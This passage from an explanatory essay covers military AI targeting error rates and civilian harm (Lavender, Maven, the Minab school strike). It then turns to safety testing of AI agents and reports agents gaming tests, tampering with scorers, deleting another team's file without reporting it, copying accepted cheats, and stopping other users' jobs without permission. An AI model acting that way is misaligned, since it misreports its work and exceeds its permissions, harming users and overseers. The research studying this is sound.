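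### What a lower threshold does

The officers said that the army changed the threshold under pressure to find more targets. "In a day without targets", one recalled, "we attacked at a lower threshold." At times this added many police officers and civil defence workers to the targets. A check of precision at one threshold is weak evidence of precision at another.

| Score | People marked | Militants among them | Precision in this group | Precision of the list so far |
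|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20,000 | 19,400 | 97% | 97% |
| Next | 17,000 | 13,900 | 82% | 90% |
| Lower | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 81% |

Lowering the threshold to include the last group reduces the whole list's precision only from 90% to 81%, but half of the newly marked people are civilians. An officer who relied on the 81% average would greatly overestimate the evidence against each newly marked person.

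A very high threshold would make an army miss many real targets. In an example of Wolf's, 99% of the people who match a target profile completely are real targets, but half of all real targets don't match it completely, so an army that required a complete match would miss them. Wolf expects commanders to weigh missed targets against false identifications. To do that properly, they would need measurements of precision near the threshold as well as across the whole list.

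### Bystanders' deaths

Even a correct identification can lead to many civilian deaths, because a bomb that kills a militant at home can also kill the family. Let q be the share of strikes aimed at a wrongly identified person and c the average number of bystanders who die in each strike. If every strike kills the person it is aimed at:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × (q + c)

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, misidentifies 10% of the targets and kills five bystanders per strike.

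| Change | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 5,100 |
| Perfect identification, with 100 fewer strikes | 4,500 |
| Perfect identification, with 100 other militants attacked instead | 5,000 |
| Half as many bystanders killed per strike | 2,600 |

In this example, perfect identification reduces civilian deaths by at most 12%, and by only 2% if the army finds replacement targets. Halving the number of bystanders killed reduces civilian deaths by 49%. The number of bystanders killed depends on where and when the army attacks and which bomb it uses, and Lavender's error rate covers none of these. According to +972 Magazine, the army used unguided bombs against junior militants to save more expensive ones. Guided bombs might still have killed bystanders because, as the RUSI commentary points out, a bomb can hit exactly where the pilot aims and still kill everyone nearby.

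The number of strikes matters just as much. If software helps an army find targets twice as fast, and the army attacks twice as many, civilian deaths double unless each strike kills fewer civilians on average. One officer said there were always more targets, with "another 36,000 waiting".

Nobody has published a count of the civilians who died in strikes on people flagged by Lavender. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war belonged to 1,340 families. This is consistent with many attacks on homes, but it doesn't show how the army chose those homes.

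### How the law of armed conflict judges an attack

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take part in the fighting, and at military objects.
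- The presumption of civilian status: if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat them as one.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

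These rules apply to each attack. As the IDF notes in its reply to the *Guardian*, commanders must judge proportionality from the information they have before the attack, not from its results. Killing civilians who nobody could have known were there therefore doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful, and an indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if it kills nobody.

The protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough to protect someone. A 50% chance of being a militant leaves doubt, but lawyers could disagree about whether 90% does. Wolf does not name a number and argues that an army's first duty is to measure the error rate of its method. If the rate is extremely high and human reviewers don't correct the errors, attacks based on the method may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

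The duty to take precautions gives a more practical test. Wolf considers a check feasible when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about 19 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. If that review caught half of the 3,700 mistakes, it would spare 1,850 people, along with anyone who would have died beside them. The army could argue that militants would escape during those days, but it would have to weigh those escapes against the lives saved.

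If officers treated 15 or 20 civilian deaths as automatically acceptable for any junior militant, they did not make the individual judgement that proportionality requires. The IDF says it does not approve strikes by category. The US military has also used numerical limits on civilian deaths, but to mark when a commander needs higher approval. An American general quoted by +972 Magazine said the limit was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander, and was 30 for one on Osama bin Laden.

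### Whether a better average can excuse an unlawful attack

Suppose an army replaces analysts who misidentify 10% of targets with software that misidentifies 5%. In 1,000 strikes, it would attack 50 fewer people by mistake. The law gives this improvement some weight. Wolf considers the choice of method one of the precautions an army must take. If two methods are equally practical, the army should use the one that endangers fewer civilians.

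But the better average would not make it lawful to attack a person whose status is in doubt, or to kill an excessive number of bystanders. These rules protect each civilian, and an army cannot make up for breaking them in one attack by taking more care in others. One of +972 Magazine's sources described the opposite approach, in which officers unsure about a target could proceed because "statistically it's fine".

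Using probabilities to identify targets cannot be unlawful in itself, because all identification is uncertain. A soldier who shoots at someone in enemy uniform also relies on a correlation, since a civilian might be wearing it. That approach goes wrong when an average replaces evidence about the person, such as a sign that a militant has given his phone to his brother. According to one officer, such mistakes were common, and a 20-second check for a male voice would not reveal them.

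Judging each attack separately also has a weakness: none of the rules listed above requires anyone to add up the deaths and ask whether the campaign was worth them. If an army makes 1,000 strikes, each with five expected civilian deaths and each judged proportionate, it can expect to kill 5,000 civilians lawfully. A government that wants to limit the total has to set its own cap.

### Legal review and testing of new weapons

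Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member countries that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each country conducts its own reviews, and few publish the results.

This kind of review suits a bomb better than a targeting system, because a bomb's blast stays much the same after approval, while officers can change a targeting system's threshold, its data and the time they spend on each recommendation. A review of Lavender at one threshold would not have covered the lower thresholds that officers reportedly used later. It is also disputed whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

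The US Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, and measures to reduce the chance and consequences of unintended attacks, but it sets no maximum error rate. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

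Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers or protected symbols such as the red cross. The article proposes a pass-or-fail test in which the software must not recommend attacking anything that carries a protected symbol. A tester could set a numerical limit for wrong recommendations and use the 3/n rule to work out how many scenes to test.

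The article also says commanders should confirm that a system works where they will use it, because patterns learned in one war may mislead in another. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military mistook water jugs in a car for explosives. The article suggests that software trained to find car bombs could make a similar mistake, although nobody has shown that an algorithm selected that car.

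Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons, so it largely leaves out software that recommends targets to people. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, a defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee for the 2027 financial year would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to such software. That would close an important gap, because an officer who approves dozens of recommendations a day may add very little judgement.

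### The argument that AI could reduce civilian harm

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argues that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure because it doesn't need to protect itself, that it doesn't act out of fear or revenge, and that it can combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can. He thinks robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly.

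One of +972 Magazine's sources made a similar argument about Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But he added that the machine's coldness "made it easier". A system's lack of anger does not stop officers from choosing a low threshold or accepting many civilian deaths, and several of the sources described a desire for revenge in the army at the time.

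Recent defenders make a more modest claim about software that assists people. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate, according to the report as republished by the NZ Herald. The RUSI commentary also says that AI could help in principle, for example by showing a commander how many civilians would die with each choice of bomb and location, but it concludes that Israel used the technology mainly to attack more targets faster.

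Better identification could save lives in some wars. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. But software would help only if it made fewer mistakes than people. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 suggest that Maven, the main American targeting system, was less accurate than human analysts. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, Air Force Times reports. The system may have improved since then.

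Identifying an object correctly is also only part of the task. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander ordered an attack on it, which killed two men. A third survived but lost an arm. He said that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the three men would have been safer if it had missed them.

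Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterward, but Maven may not have been the cause, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year. To test Arkin's claim or the IDF's, researchers would need to know how many civilians died in each strike, whether the strike used AI, and what the military would have attacked without it. Armed forces usually keep the last two secret.

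### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from about 150 to more than 175. Most of the dead were children. An initial American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not published a final conclusion.

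The Pentagon has also not disclosed what part AI played. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons during the campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in March, former officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed humans for the strike on the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the unpublished inquiry blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. These accounts are compatible, since people may have failed to update a database and then trusted a recommendation based on it.

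An ordinary accuracy test might not have prevented the school strike. If the database listed the school as part of the military compound next door, software could match the building to its record correctly and still recommend the school as a target. Testers would also have to check the records, for example by comparing a random sample with recent images. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public maps. Such software might have caught the error that AI reportedly passed on. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

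An error rate would also understate the scale of the disaster. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If the school had been the only wrong target, the error rate would have been about 0.007%.

Crootof argues that the Pentagon should not be able to blame the technology. Starting in 2022, it hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but it later eliminated their positions. A fair comparison would therefore include both the same military without AI and the AI system with those people still in place.

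### A proposal to suspend systems after grave civilian harm

Brian Hudson, a political analyst, proposes a "civilian stop rule" in Foreign Policy In Focus. The military would have to suspend an AI system in similar missions if there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed limit.

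Under the rule, victims would not first have to prove that AI was at fault, which they can't do while the evidence is secret. The military would also have a reason to investigate quickly, because it would want the system back. Nearly eight months after Minab, the public was still waiting for the inquiry's findings.

In a large campaign, however, even a very accurate system would probably trigger the rule. If each strike had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster like Minab, the chance of at least one such disaster in 13,500 strikes would be 74%. A suspension would therefore be poor evidence that the system was worse than human analysts. If the system was better, and the military kept attacking at the same pace without it, the suspension would lead to more civilian deaths. But the pace would probably fall without the system, because Maven shortened planning that had once taken weeks.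 An enemy could also try to trigger the rule by inventing civilian deaths or hiding behind civilians, so someone independent would have to decide what counts as credible evidence.

A narrower suspension would avoid some of these drawbacks. After Minab, the military could have stopped using Maven's recommendations for any building without a recent image and a fresh human check, while still using the system for targets such as missile launchers in open country. But to choose the right restriction, it would have needed to know which part of the process had failed. Until it knew, suspending the system for all strikes on buildings near civilians would have been safer than guessing which narrower restriction was enough.

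## AI agents tested alone and deployed in groups

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as running programs, editing files or sending messages. Agents now work for millions of people, and many share files, budgets or calendars with other agents. Developers mostly test a model by itself and report how often it misbehaves per prompt or per task.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that before releasing a model, developers typically run hundreds or thousands of test prompts and look for any answer that shows the unwanted behaviour. Released models then handle billions of prompts a day. If 1,000 test prompts produce no bad answer, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow up to three million bad answers per billion prompts.

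### Gray Swan's cheating test

On December 1, 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

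The table combines scores from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
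| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models could be. If the test had 250 runs per model, a score of 0.8% would mean two cases of cheating, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 2.9%.

Most public safety data come from developers' own tests, as InternetUA notes, so an outside test that uses the same scenarios for every model is useful. Gray Swan tests models as they are released, which mainly helps businesses decide whether to use them. A business that refused any model with a score above 5% would be applying a per-decision standard.

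### Why the score is not a rate of cheating in use

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day. Multiplying by 0.8% gives 8,000 cases of cheating, but this assumes that every task offers as much opportunity to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios do. A better estimate is:

cases of cheating = tasks × share of tasks with an opportunity to cheat × cheating rate when there is one

If one task in 100 offers such an opportunity, the company should expect 80 cases a day. The number could also exceed 8,000 if the company's tasks produce such cases at a higher rate than the test did.

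The score gives all 25 scenarios equal weight, but some are more common than others in real use. Suppose a test has only two scenarios. Model A cheats in 2% of runs in the first and 10% in the second, so its score is 6%. Model B cheats in 5% and 1%, so its score is 3%. If 90% of a customer's tasks resemble the first scenario and the rest resemble the second, model A will cheat in 2.8% of tasks and model B in 4.6%, even though model B has the better score.

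Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that a preview version of Claude Mythos had the lowest rate, 7.8%. AISI treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases. The American standards agency NIST also cautions that its own counts are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

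User reports don't show how often agents cause harm either, because they don't include the number of tasks that agents carried out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. Only 6% concern reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan tests for, while 17% concern destructive actions such as deleting files.

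### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these rates come from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens when agents can see each other's work. Vaid fixed the plans for the experiments in advance. They included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests for checking its code was wrong, so a correct program would always fail that test. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve properly. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

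When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted. An automatic checker labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. One sentence can therefore change the cheating rate of an agent tested alone about sevenfold.

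Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it showed that the checker had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of this difference may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would affect neighbours alike.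 The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence that agents respond to what they see.

The effect varies greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments, including the networks, used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The results show that cheating can spread quickly among some agents, but the experiments did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

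### Why errors that spread need a different calculation

Suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. The checker accepts every cheat, and all the agents then read the record. In the second round, 94% cheat if the record contains a cheat, and 4% if it doesn't.

chance of at least one cheat in the first round = 1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 0.687

average number of cheats in the second round = 16 × (0.687 × 0.94 + 0.313 × 0.04) = 10.5

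| Second round | Agents that err independently | Agents that copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cheats | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Chance that at least ten agents cheat | 1 in 66 million | 69% |

Testing agents alone understates the average ninefold and makes a mass failure, which is the most likely result, look practically impossible. Waymo's cars repeated one fault because they shared software, but agents can also pick up a fault from each other's work after release.

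Copying also reduces how much a test can prove. Suppose a tester runs 188 teams of 16 agents, about 3,000 agents in all, and none of them cheats. Agents in the same team are not independent, so the tester has only 188 independent trials. By the 3/n rule, these show that fewer than 1.6% of teams have a cheating agent. If all 3,000 agents were independent, the same rule would put the cheating rate per agent below 0.1%.

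The calculation also suggests that agents would have less reason to copy cheats if the checker rejected them. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before any code is accepted. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole system

A team can also cause harm without any agent breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

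The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The goals were therefore incompatible, and the agents had to choose between them. With the preview version of Claude Mythos, the team's software had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

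The pattern changed when the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. The Mythos team did only 3 points worse than the single agent, the smallest gap of the five models. A buyer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Adjusting statistically for all three behaviours reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. This cannot prove the cause, and the same behaviours explained much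 less of the gap for the news recommender.

Changing how the team works provides stronger evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to edit anyone's work, raised average sensitivity by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

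The safety score does not penalize unnecessary treatment, so software that treated everyone would score 100%. But an unnecessary treatment cost only $3,500 more than a discharge, while a missed case was fatal, so most people would prefer the single agent's choice. The patient records were synthetic, and the researchers tested only Claude models.

### Agents that work for different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of agents that had no common goal. Each agent worked for a different user, and the users' requests competed for something scarce. The paper compared these groups with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other.

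| Shared resource | Model | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two results are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic result is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator fulfilled one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

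The causes differed by setting. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. Participation among Sonnet 5 agents fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. With group bookings, agents often paid before reading their messages. The user's request had almost always reached the paying agent's inbox, but it had entered the agent's working text before the agent paid in only 47% to 67% of cases.

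Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 never did. But trials with interference usually produced more total value than trials of the same scenario without it. A per-decision standard that forbade interference would count each case as an error, but agents could score better for interfering under a standard based only on total value, even though other users lost work.

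No single remedy worked in every setting. A lead agent helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group bookings. In group bookings, 73% of failed Opus 5 trials succeeded when software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's result to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Separate agents therefore need not do worse, but a designer has to find the right fix for each setting, and using a coordinator may be impossible when the agents belong to different companies.

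Group results can change even when the average agent behaves the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose resource A, chose resource B, or waited. A group completed all eight available jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When every member of a group was given the same number, 160 of the 216 agents chose A. When members were given different numbers, 158 did, but now nine of the 24 groups completed every job, because their members no longer all tended to choose alike. If every agent in 18 groups chose A and every agent in the other six chose B, three-quarters of the choices would be A, about the same share as in the experiment, but no group would complete all its jobs.

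### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Even for agents that work alone, a developer needs a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A prompt that seems harmless in one trial may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer. Their method has four steps:

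1. Draw a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same mixture that users will send.
2. Estimate the chance p that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, by sampling many answers or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest chances and fit a line that relates −ln(p) to the number of prompts, with both on logarithmic scales.
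4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

On such a line, −ln(p) for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01% chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln(p) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

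| Prompts | −ln(p) | Chance for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The developer can also estimate the chance of at least one bad answer among all n prompts:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A model can therefore be likely to fail at least once even if no single prompt is very risky.

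Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against results from larger sets of prompts. When they predicted the chance that the riskiest prompt would produce a specific dangerous chemical or biological instruction, their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

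Many of the probabilities were tiny, so an estimate that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful. In a test closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those with useful instructions, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. It was about 1.15 in tests of whether a model would choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

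The method's main assumption is that test prompts resemble those sent in actual use. Jones and colleagues suggest taking prompts from past usage or a small beta test. This works better for ordinary users than for attackers, who change their approach when an attempt fails. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break models' safeguards. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of 133 times each. A random sample of messages could easily miss an attack that one skilled person then repeats.

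The researchers also extended their forecasts by a factor of about 1,000 at most. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would require a factor of a million, and nobody can run a billion prompts first to check whether the trend stays linear.

### Testing groups before release

The formula for the chance of at least one bad answer assumes that errors are independent, so it fails if one agent's cheating makes further cheating more likely. A developer could instead treat a whole team's run as one trial and forecast the chance that the team causes harm, but this takes much more computation. Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish 74 scenarios. Running all of them once with Opus 5 takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), or 46 million per scenario. A thousand runs of an average scenario would take 46 billion.

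Developers can reduce the amount of testing needed by focusing on the situations most likely to cause trouble. They could put an accepted cheat in a team's shared record and measure how many agents copy it, as Vaid did. This would show whether a single failure is likely to spread, though not how often agents cheat in actual use.

Releasing a model gradually provides more realistic evidence. If a model will eventually receive a billion prompts a day, giving it to 1% of users produces ten million real prompts a day, so the developer has to extrapolate only a hundredfold. But if those users are chosen at random, only about one in 10,000 interactions between two users' agents would involve the new model on both sides (1% × 1%), and the developer could miss a problem that appears only in those interactions. Giving the model to everyone in a few organisations would expose the same number of people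 but produce far more of these interactions.
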